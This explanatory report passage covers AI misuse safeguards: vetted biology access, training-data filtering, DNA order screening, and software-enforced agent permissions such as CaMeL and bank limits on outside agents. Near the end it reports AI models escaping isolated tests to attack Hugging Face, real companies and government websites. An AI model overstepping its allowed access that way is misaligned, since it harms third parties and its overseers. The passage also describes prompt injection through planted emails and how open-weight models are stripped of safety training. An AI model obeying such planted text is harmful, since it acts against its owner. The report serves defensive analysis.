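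Anthropic took longer to set up a programme for its strongest models. On 27 August 2026, it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists, but biologists and chemists could use only Opus models for work in those fields. The company was setting up a separate scheme with the US government for using Mythos models in the life sciences, and had just enrolled the first participants. By November this scheme had become the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which vetted researchers can apply to use Mythos 5.2. The programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that permit more biology than the standard ones.

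Mythos conversations are retained for 30 days by default, so participants give up some privacy. Some cybersecurity customers are exempt, but the published terms do not extend that exemption to life scientists. A company designing a drug may hesitate to store details of an unpatented molecule on somebody else's servers. The planned option to store conversations in a customer's own systems would remove much of this concern.

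OpenAI's scheme, as the company described it in mid-2026, is narrower. According to *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, and they request an application through their account representative. A scientist at a small laboratory without such an agreement has no obvious way to apply. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and how it plans to use the model. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weapons and monitors for abuse. The company admits that its standard safeguards cause considerable friction for some legitimate researchers.

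Biology has one advantage over security testing because many universities and companies have a biosafety committee that must approve risky experiments before they begin. An AI developer could ask users for proof that the committee approved their particular project, which would be evidence of authorisation as well as identity. This check would not help researchers in countries or companies without such committees, and a government running a weapons programme could produce any paperwork required.

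In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). The company blocked them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). A check limited to whether the applicant was a real scientist might have admitted all of them. But much vaccine research could also support biological weapons, so the five cases alone do not establish that anyone was building one.

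### Removing the knowledge

Classifiers and account checks protect a model only while it stays on its developer's servers. Rescorla explains that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters and retrain it to undo its safety training, with little loss of ability, and that people already share uncensored versions of popular models. The developer can't withdraw a model after publishing it, even if someone later finds a better way to strip its protections.

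Knowledge that a model never learned is harder to restore. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. A list of keywords picked out suspect documents, which a classifier then reviewed. Filtering accounted for less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

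The most strictly filtered models scored close to chance on questions about hazardous biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then retrained the models on text about biological threats to see whether the knowledge would return. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after training, failed with less than a tenth as much text.

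This is strong evidence that filtering makes an attacker's work harder, but not that it makes it impossible. Three hundred million tokens is a tiny fraction of a full training run, and a well-funded group could use more. It would also need to collect suitable text and know enough to recognise it, and a novice wants the model's help with those tasks.

The filtered models could still use the missing information if it appeared in the prompt, and a search tool could supply it in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one of several layers of protection. Many agents now search the web by default, so a filtered agent may have access to published papers it never saw in training. Developers can restrict the search tool on models they host, but users can connect a downloaded model to any source.

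Honest researchers can exploit the same weakness. A vaccine laboratory can give a filtered model its own papers and get useful help with them, but the model would lack the background knowledge to notice what the papers leave out. The study found that unrelated abilities survived, but virology is closely related to the removed material. Approval from the developer would help a virologist only if the developer also trained an unfiltered model for vetted users.

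Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering training data had a greater effect in larger models, despite doubts that the earlier result would hold in models that might work out missing facts from the rest of science. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents, with less damage to other subjects. On medicine, their largest filtered model performed like an ordinary model trained with about 7,000 times less computing. Their largest model was still small by commercial standards, so the trend may not continue.

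Filtering has worked less well in models trained on genetic sequences than in models trained on human language. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that retraining could, in some cases, quickly restore the excluded knowledge. Related sequences left in the training data may teach such a model much of what the filter was meant to remove.

Filtering training data is still one of the few protections that remain in an open-weight model after users download it. Its value to the public depends on how many developers adopt it. If nine developers filter their data and a tenth releases an equally capable unfiltered model, an attacker will download that one. Filtering also can't change models already released. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so a US or EU law would reach only some of the leading developers.

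### Controlling the materials

A person who knows how to make a pathogen still needs physical materials. Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA from companies that build it to a customer's specification, and many of these companies screen their orders. The process has three steps:

- The company checks who the customer is and whether they plausibly have a legitimate use for the order.
- Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
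- If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews the order, may ask for evidence such as biosafety approval, and then fills or refuses it.

Companies that screen gene orders have better evidence than a chatbot's classifier does. A customer can lie about a project, but the company sees the sequence it will make and needs a delivery address. It still has to judge the customer, because vaccine developers also order genes from dangerous viruses. However, only a small share of orders should need a specialist's review, and a review usually means a delay for an honest customer instead of a refusal, so *C* in the blocking rule is low.

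#### What the law requires

In the United States, rules on the most dangerous organisms are much stricter than rules on DNA. Anyone who wants to keep a select agent, which is a pathogen or toxin on a government list, must register their laboratory, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. Making a biological weapon is a crime.

Screening of DNA orders has depended mostly on voluntary practice and conditions attached to research funding. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, has a common screening protocol, but membership is voluntary. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework that would require researchers spending federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without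 a new version. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, also tied screening to federal funding and called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. None of these measures requires companies to screen orders from private buyers.

Lawmakers have proposed going further. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 included duties for DNA suppliers, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a US bill in early 2026 to make screening compulsory. The United Kingdom's 2024 guidance is voluntary. In September 2026 Gounder still listed DNA screening and federal rules for risky research among the gaps in US protection. She wrote that there were "no legal guardrails" against nefarious use. That is too sweeping, since there are rules on select agents, but it fairly describes how little the law required of DNA suppliers.

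Voluntary screening rewards companies that do less of it, because screening costs money and delays deliveries, and a customer refused by one supplier can try another. A legal duty on every supplier to screen would remove the commercial advantage of skipping the checks, at least in the countries that adopt it.

#### A flaw in the screening software

Screening software has to recognise a dangerous sequence before anyone can review the order. Wittmann and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) tested whether AI protein design tools had made this harder. They used openly available tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of proteins of concern, then ran the sequences through four screening programs, which could not reliably detect them.

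The researchers told governments and suppliers before publishing, and worked with the programs' makers to fix the software. After the update, it caught on average about 97% of the altered sequences judged most likely to keep their harmful function. The team relied on computer predictions to judge which proteins would work and made none of them, so nobody knows exactly how dangerous the original gap was or how dangerous the remaining 3% is.

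The study is evidence both against and for material controls. Nobody designing the older software had foreseen AI tools of this kind, so a safeguard in the physical supply chain also depended on foresight. But the flaw was in a small number of programs, and their makers could fix it within months for every supplier that used them. Nobody can update every downloaded copy of an open-weight model this way. The researchers also restricted access to their most sensitive data and methods. Scientists who want access have to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which checks their identity and purpose.

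### Rescorla's downstream argument

Rescorla would put most of the effort into controls like these. He observes that guardrails on hosted models are modestly effective at best, and that attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Sophisticated users can avoid those guardrails by running an open-weight model, and no law can make people return the copies they already have. He concludes that preventing these users from misusing AI is impractical, and that policy should concentrate on what follows the misuse.

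For biological and chemical weapons, he lists restrictions on precursor materials, efforts to detect people trying to acquire them, screening of synthesis orders, and police and intelligence work. All of these can happen before anyone is hurt, so "downstream" here means after the model has answered, not necessarily after an attack.

The argument is convincing for skilled attackers. The Intelligence Community judges in its 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state employs its own scientists and can run any open-weight model. A refusal from Fable might slow it but would hardly stop it. Some of Rescorla's measures would not stop it either, because a government can make DNA in its own laboratories. Intelligence work, diplomacy and rapid vaccine production are more relevant to that threat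 than screening DNA orders.

It also works well for frequent misuse whose harm can be undone, such as phishing. A bank may reverse a fraudulent payment, and defenders can learn from each attempt, so they can tolerate a system that sometimes fails.

With a contagious pathogen, one failure may be too many. Suppose ten groups try to obtain dangerous material, and controls stop each of them with 95% reliability. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one group succeeds is

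1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%.

If limits on AI models prevent five of the groups from getting far enough to try, the chance falls to about 23%. Improving the material controls to 99% instead would reduce it to about 10%, and doing both would reduce it to about 5%. These numbers are invented, and a group that obtains the material may still fail in the laboratory. But the example shows that the earlier limits are useful even when downstream controls are good. It also supports Rescorla's priorities, since better material controls reduce the chance more than halving the number of attempts does.

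How much the earlier limits achieve depends on whether attackers lack knowledge. Rescorla compares biology with nuclear weapons. In one experiment, two physicists designed a plausible nuclear bomb from published sources, so the main obstacle to building one is getting the nuclear material. Many materials for biological and chemical weapons are easier to get, but the laboratory work is difficult and sometimes dangerous for those doing it. He notes evidence that AI models can already outperform experts on questions about biological laboratory technique.

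This comparison weakens the case for relying on downstream measures alone. If materials are a smaller obstacle in biology than in nuclear weapons, controlling them protects less and withholding expert help protects more. Rescorla's main claim is also about sophisticated users, whereas guardrails are most likely to stop an amateur who needs a model to explain each step and correct his mistakes. He could turn to an open-weight model, but Rescorla expects that he would have to find his own computing power and accept somewhat worse results.

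As in cybersecurity, the delay is most useful if governments act during it. A legal duty to screen DNA orders could remain effective however many new open-weight models are released. If lawmakers leave screening voluntary, attackers will eventually have better models and find the same gaps in the supply chain.

Developers can apply the same test as in cybersecurity and reserve the strictest blocks for help that open-weight models can't give. The question about removing human DNA from patients' samples doesn't meet that test, but advanced help with dangerous pathogens may. Even a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic would justify refusing many honest virologists for a time, provided most of them could get help through vetted access.

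## AI agents with permissions enforced in software

A company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse an order no matter what the customer has learned from an AI model. A business that uses an AI agent can protect itself similarly by putting a check between the model and the systems it acts on. For example, if an agent has no access to the payroll, nobody can trick it into changing a salary.

Enforcing an AI agent's permissions in software applies the principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the permissions a task needs. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle in 1975, along with complete mediation, which requires a system to check every attempt to use a resource. Neither principle assumes that the program is intelligent or well behaved, so both apply to AI agents with little change.

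### Instructions and enforced rules

A language model only produces text. To pay a bill, it writes a structured request, such as "pay supplier 31 €400", and ordinary software makes the payment. The owner of an agent can therefore put a spending limit in the model's instructions or in the payment software. If she tells the model never to pay more than €2,000, it will usually obey. If she programs the software to reject larger amounts, the model may still request a payment of €20,000, but the money will not leave the account.

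Enforcing permissions in software matters most when someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. The model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Suppose each email containing planted instructions has an independent 1% chance of working. If an attacker sends 200 of them, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. A payment limit does not change that probability, but it caps what the attacker gains from each success.

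### An agent that pays invoices

A small company might use an agent to read email and pay invoices. The owner gives it the permissions in the table and enforces them in software. The agent has no access to the web or to other files.

| What the agent can do | Enforced limit |
|---|---|
| Read email | Only the mailbox for invoices |
| Look up suppliers | It cannot add a supplier or change a bank account |
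| Pay invoices | Only to a listed supplier's account, once per invoice number, up to €2,000 each and €5,000 a day |
| Request a larger payment | The owner has to approve it in her banking app |
| Send email | Only standard replies to listed suppliers |

A stranger could send an email with hidden instructions for the agent to pay €1,900 into a new account. Even if the model obeys, the payment software rejects the payment because the account is not on the list. The stranger could instead imitate a real supplier and send an invoice for goods that nobody ordered. The agent might pay it, but the money would go to the real supplier, who could return it. A dishonest supplier is more dangerous because its account is already on the list. If the owner reviews the payments every Friday, such a supplier could take at most €25,000 in a working week, whereas an agent with unrestricted access could lose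 everything in the account.

The agent can also misread an invoice without being attacked. If it reads €1,850 as €18,500, the payment exceeds the limit and the owner sees it. If it reads €185 as €1,850, the payment goes through. The software will not pay the same invoice number twice, but a reminder with a new number could lead to a second payment. The limits therefore allow some small mistakes, and an honest supplier will usually refund the overpayment.

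Finally, suppose the owner's company is about to go bankrupt and she wants to move its money out of her creditors' reach. She registers a second company, adds it to the supplier list and uses it to invoice the first. The agent pays the invoices, and every payment complies with the rules. She can also raise the €2,000 limit if it gets in her way, so permissions that protect her from the agent do little to protect anyone she wants to defraud.

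An employee attempting the same fraud would be easier to stop, because the company could require a colleague to approve new suppliers. Stopping an owner requires someone independent, such as a bank or an auditor, and they would need evidence about the second company that isn't in the payment software.

### How many rules software can enforce

Most rules are more complex than a payment limit. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured how many of an agent's rules ordinary code can enforce. They call checks written in code symbolic guardrails. In neural guardrails, by contrast, a second AI model judges what the agent is doing, and that model can also be wrong.

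They began by reviewing 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of agents. In 49 of them, the agent had no safety rules, and the designers expected it to know, for example, that it should not help forge a passport. Another 19 had only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven had rules precise enough to check against a record of the agent's actions. In five of those, the rules covered all the agent's work, and all five tested agents built for a narrow job, such as customer service.

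The researchers then examined the rules for three agents. Two came from benchmarks with precise rules: τ²-Bench, which includes an airline's customer service agent, and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. They treated each sentence of the written policies as a possible requirement, which gave them 120 for the airline and 18 for the car. The third agent, a medical records assistant, came from MedAgentBench, which had no safety policy, so they used AI models to write one. A model drafted 50 requirements directly. An automated hazard analysis, a method for identifying ways a system could cause harm, produced thousands more, from which the researchers sampled and refined another 38.

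Removing sentences that were not really requirements for the agent left 126 requirements. Code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. That included 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records. Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93, which is 70% of all the requirements. The other five needed more elaborate methods, such as tracking where information goes.

Most of the simple checks run before a tool carries out a request. Before cancelling a ticket, the software can confirm that it belongs to the customer who is asking and that the flight has not left. Before the car's assistant uses certain controls, the software can show the driver the details and wait for approval. In the original benchmarks, many of these rules existed only as instructions to the model.

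Code could not enforce rules about tone, such as a requirement that a medical assistant stay neutral, or a rule against making up information. Enforcing some rules about procedure, such as asking for a customer's details before discussing the trip, would have required redesigning the agent. Other rules depended on interpretation. The airline's agent was allowed to offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asked for it, but customers can ask in many ways.

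Hong and colleagues suggest that a company could make this last rule enforceable by blocking compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A customer who writes "you owe me for the hotel" would then get nothing. The new rule is precise, but not quite what the company wanted. This is another example of Hart's "open texture", because a programmer has to decide in advance how to treat a doubtful case that the original wording left open.

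### The effect on the agent's work

Hong and colleagues tested whether extra checks make an agent less useful by running each benchmark with and without them. They used two OpenAI models, and an AI model played the user.

| Agent | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
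| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, no run broke any of the rules they covered, because the software rejects every request that would break one. More surprisingly, the agents also completed more tasks. The improvements for the car and for medical records were statistically significant, while those for the airline, with only 50 tasks, could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the improvements to the error message that comes with a rejected request, which lets the model try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

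The rates of rule-breaking may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted a run as unsafe when the agent could not supply a fact that a check needed, such as the customer's identity, even if the run did no harm. Better models also break fewer rules, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o, and both models are now old. But agents break rules more often when attacked. In 50 medical tasks written to lure the agent into breaking a rule, GPT-5 broke one 62% of the time without the checks.

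The medical experiment also shows that the people who set up enforcement need detailed knowledge of the work. The researchers left out ten enforceable rules, such as which dosage units are right for which drug, because they had no medical expert to fill in the details. A hospital could supply those details, but someone who deploys a general assistant for any task would have to write rules for work that nobody has yet described.

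### CaMeL: separating instructions from data

Simple permissions are less useful when an attacker can do harm by combining actions that are each allowed. Suppose a company's owner lets her agent email anyone. Hidden text in an invoice might then make the agent send the company's supplier list to a competitor. The agent needs to read the list and send email for its ordinary work, so rules that check each action separately would not stop the attack.

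In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, published in 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich propose a design called CaMeL to prevent this. It builds on an idea from the programmer Simon Willison, who suggested splitting an agent's work between two models. If the owner asks the agent to pay this morning's invoice from her printer, CaMeL works as follows:

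1. A privileged model reads only the owner's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the amount, look up the printer's account and pay.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and extracts the amount. It has no tools, so it can't pay or send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each piece of data with its source and with who may receive it.
4. Before each action, the software compares the labels with a security policy. The policy might require, for example, that an account number come from the supplier list and never from an email.

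Hidden text in the invoice never reaches the privileged model, so it cannot add a step to the program. It may cause the quarantined model to return the wrong amount, but the policy can still block a payment that depends on untrusted data or require the owner's approval.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. An earlier version of the paper reported 67%. CaMeL also typically used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

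CaMeL's provable security extends only to what the policies cover. If the owner asks for a summary of an email, hidden text can still make the summary misleading, and she may act on it. CaMeL also works poorly when the plan depends on what the agent reads. If the owner says "do whatever my accountant asks in her email", the model that writes the plan is not allowed to see the request. The design also treats the user's instructions as trusted, so if the fraudulent owner asks it to pay her own company, it produces a secure and accurate program to do so.

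Later designs try to make the separation less rigid. FIDES, developed by Microsoft researchers in 2025, labels information by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and restricts the agent's actions based on the labels of what it has read. Hong and colleagues also list PCAS, which similarly tracks the origin of data. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues adapted the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. These agents normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one, but the planner in this design writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of computer tasks. An attacker could not add new steps but could sometimes steer the agent down the wrong branch by changing what was on the screen, so the researchers recommend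 further protection.

These results suggest that strict separation limits an agent more when its work is less predictable. It has little effect on an invoice agent, because most invoices need the same few steps, but a much larger effect on an agent that has to explore unfamiliar websites.

### Policies written for each task

A permanent permission has to be broad enough for every task the agent might do. The invoice agent can pay out €5,000 in a day even if its only job that day is to pay a printer €640. A policy written for that one job could allow only a single payment of up to €640 to the printer, which would limit the loss from an attack or a mistake to that amount.

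The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, offers a way to decide what such a policy should permit. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist in confidence, but sending it to the patient's employer breaks the norms under which the patient disclosed it.

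*AirGapAgent*, a 2024 paper by Bagdasarian and colleagues at Google, describes an AI agent whose access to personal data is restricted in software. Before the agent talks to an outsider, a separate model selects the personal data the task requires and withholds the rest. In one test, an ordinary agent protected 94% of user data, but only 45% after a single deceptive message. With the separate model in place, the agent protected 97% because it did not have the withheld data to reveal.

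In *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), Tsai and Bagdasarian extended the idea from data to actions. They observe that deleting an email may be right or wrong depending on its contents and the user's goal. In their system, Conseca, a language model writes a policy for each task using the user's request and other trusted information. Ordinary code enforces the policy, which a person can read beforehand.

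In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues suggest translating permissions stated in everyday language, such as "you may pay my printer but nobody else", into formal access settings that software can apply and an auditor can inspect. The agent would also carry a credential that lets a bank or website verify who delegated the task to it.

### Where intent comes back

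Someone still has to work out what the user wants. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards for online services, explains why this is harder with agents. When people click a button on an ordinary website, the click leaves a clear record of what they agreed to. An agent may instead receive a scanned invoice and a spoken comment, and has to interpret how much authority the user meant to give it.

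Users could resolve every doubtful case by approving each action themselves, but South expects that as agents spread, people will face thousands of approval requests and start granting them by reflex. If an agent asked about 200 actions a day and each request took ten seconds to read, the user would spend 33 minutes a day on approvals. Giving broad permission in advance avoids the interruptions but conflicts with least privilege. Setting a policy for each task is a compromise, since the user approves one short policy and the software checks each step against it.

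Hong and colleagues object that writing a policy for every task brings back the original problem. Most users can't write formal rules, so a model has to write them. The model can make mistakes, which the software then enforces as strictly as the correct rules.

This is a good reason to keep permanent limits underneath the temporary ones, but policies for each task are still useful. If a model writes the policy before the agent opens any email, instructions hidden in an email cannot influence it. The user can also check the model's single judgement, whereas an unrestricted agent makes dozens that nobody sees.

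The objection is harder to answer when the user is the one misusing the agent. Suppose someone asks an agent to test "my server" for weaknesses and gives its address. A model can write a policy that confines the agent to that address and forbids it to delete anything, which protects neighbouring servers. But if the user does not own the server, the policy authorises an attack on someone else's machine. The model that wrote it relied on the same unsupported claim that attackers made in the Talos logs.

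The policy would be much better evidence of authorisation if the server's owner had to issue it. South and colleagues' credentials could make that possible, because a service can check who granted a permission before it lets an agent in. However, an intruder who exploits a flaw bypasses that check, so an AI developer would have to demand the owner's credential before allowing its model to attack the server. That would be a form of vetted access for each job, and an attacker could still use a model whose developer did not require the credential.

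### When the limits fail

Limits can also fail when the software or test environment does not enforce them properly. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, whose staff then struggled to get help from models with guardrails. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) reported a similar failure at Anthropic the same month. In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had also acted improperly on real websites, including some US government sites (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

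Anthropic responded to the October findings by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The cutoff applies to all internal evaluations and will last until the company is confident it can control its agents (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, in Ukrainian). Anthropic had found the incidents afterward, in a review that began in July. It also acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer.

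That admission strengthens the case for limits outside the model, and the incidents show that those limits need testing too. Removing web access is cruder than listing what an agent may do on each website, but easier to verify. However, an evaluation without the live web reveals less about how an agent will behave once customers connect it to real websites.

### US banks and outside agents

Businesses can also restrict the agents their customers use. In October 2026 several large US banks began blocking or limiting agents that their customers had chosen. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told investors on 13 October that letting in just any outside agent would be "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". A spokesperson said the bank blocks outside agents that try to access accounts using customers' login details (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, Fortune).

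Giving an agent a customer's password lets it do everything the customer can, including move all the money, which is close to the opposite of least privilege. It also makes the agent look like the customer. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based mainly on unnamed sources, found that many banks could not tell whether an agent was following the customer's wishes. Some banks had seen agents appear to act without any instruction. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, although sources told Mills it had begun blocking outside agents.

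The restrictions vary. The table draws on Hong's article and on *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. For comparison, the table also includes Scalable Capital, a German firm that opened its platform to AI assistants in August.

| Firm | Rule for outside agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | They cannot log in as the customer, who can share data through approved services instead |
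| Citigroup | They cannot log in to accounts or make transactions directly |
| Bank of America | It restricts access, and its chief executive wants a person to help authorise money leaving an account |
| Charles Schwab | It blocks unauthorised agents but plans a controlled connection to balances and research, without transfers |
| Scalable Capital | They can place trades that the user approves, but cannot make payments or withdraw money |

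Most US banks have allowed read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills. Like existing budgeting apps, an agent with this access can see an account but can't act on it. Because the agent can't request a transfer, the bank doesn't have to judge whether the customer, the agent or a criminal is behind one. Read-only access still exposes private information, and it makes an agent much less useful. The invoice agent could read bills and prepare payments, but its owner would have to send each one herself.

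Read-only access would not stop the fraudulent owner either, since she can log in and approve the transfers to her second company. The bank could catch her only through its ordinary fraud checks, which look at where the money goes.

Banks could let AI agents do more if they could recognise an agent and see what its user had authorised. South recommends replacing impersonation with delegated authority, in which an agent identifies itself as separate from the user and proves what it may do on the user's behalf. Meta, whose assistant Muse offers financial guidance, is developing Poppy with the customer service company Sierra, a standard for how an agent identifies itself and obtains the customer's permission. A bank would still have to decide how far to trust permission given by a confused or deceived customer.

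The banks also have commercial reasons for caution. Schwab is promoting its own AI assistant. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move savings to wherever they earn most. A US current account pays about 0.1% interest on average, while some online banks and investment platforms pay between 3.3% and 5%. The head of Wells Fargo called the fear greatly exaggerated, because customers can already move their money online in minutes. Even so, a ban on transfers by agents protects banks' low-interest deposits as well as customers, so a regulator could reasonably ask a bank to show that a narrower limit, such as a cap on each transfer, would not be safe enough.

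Who pays when an agent loses a customer's money is also unsettled. Dimon said customers who authorise an outside agent are responsible for that decision. 财联社 notes that no US federal law fully divides responsibility between the developer, the company that deploys an agent and the user. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI developers should not be exempt from liability. If customers bear the whole loss, developers and banks have less reason to build narrow permissions, although they are much better placed than customers to do so.
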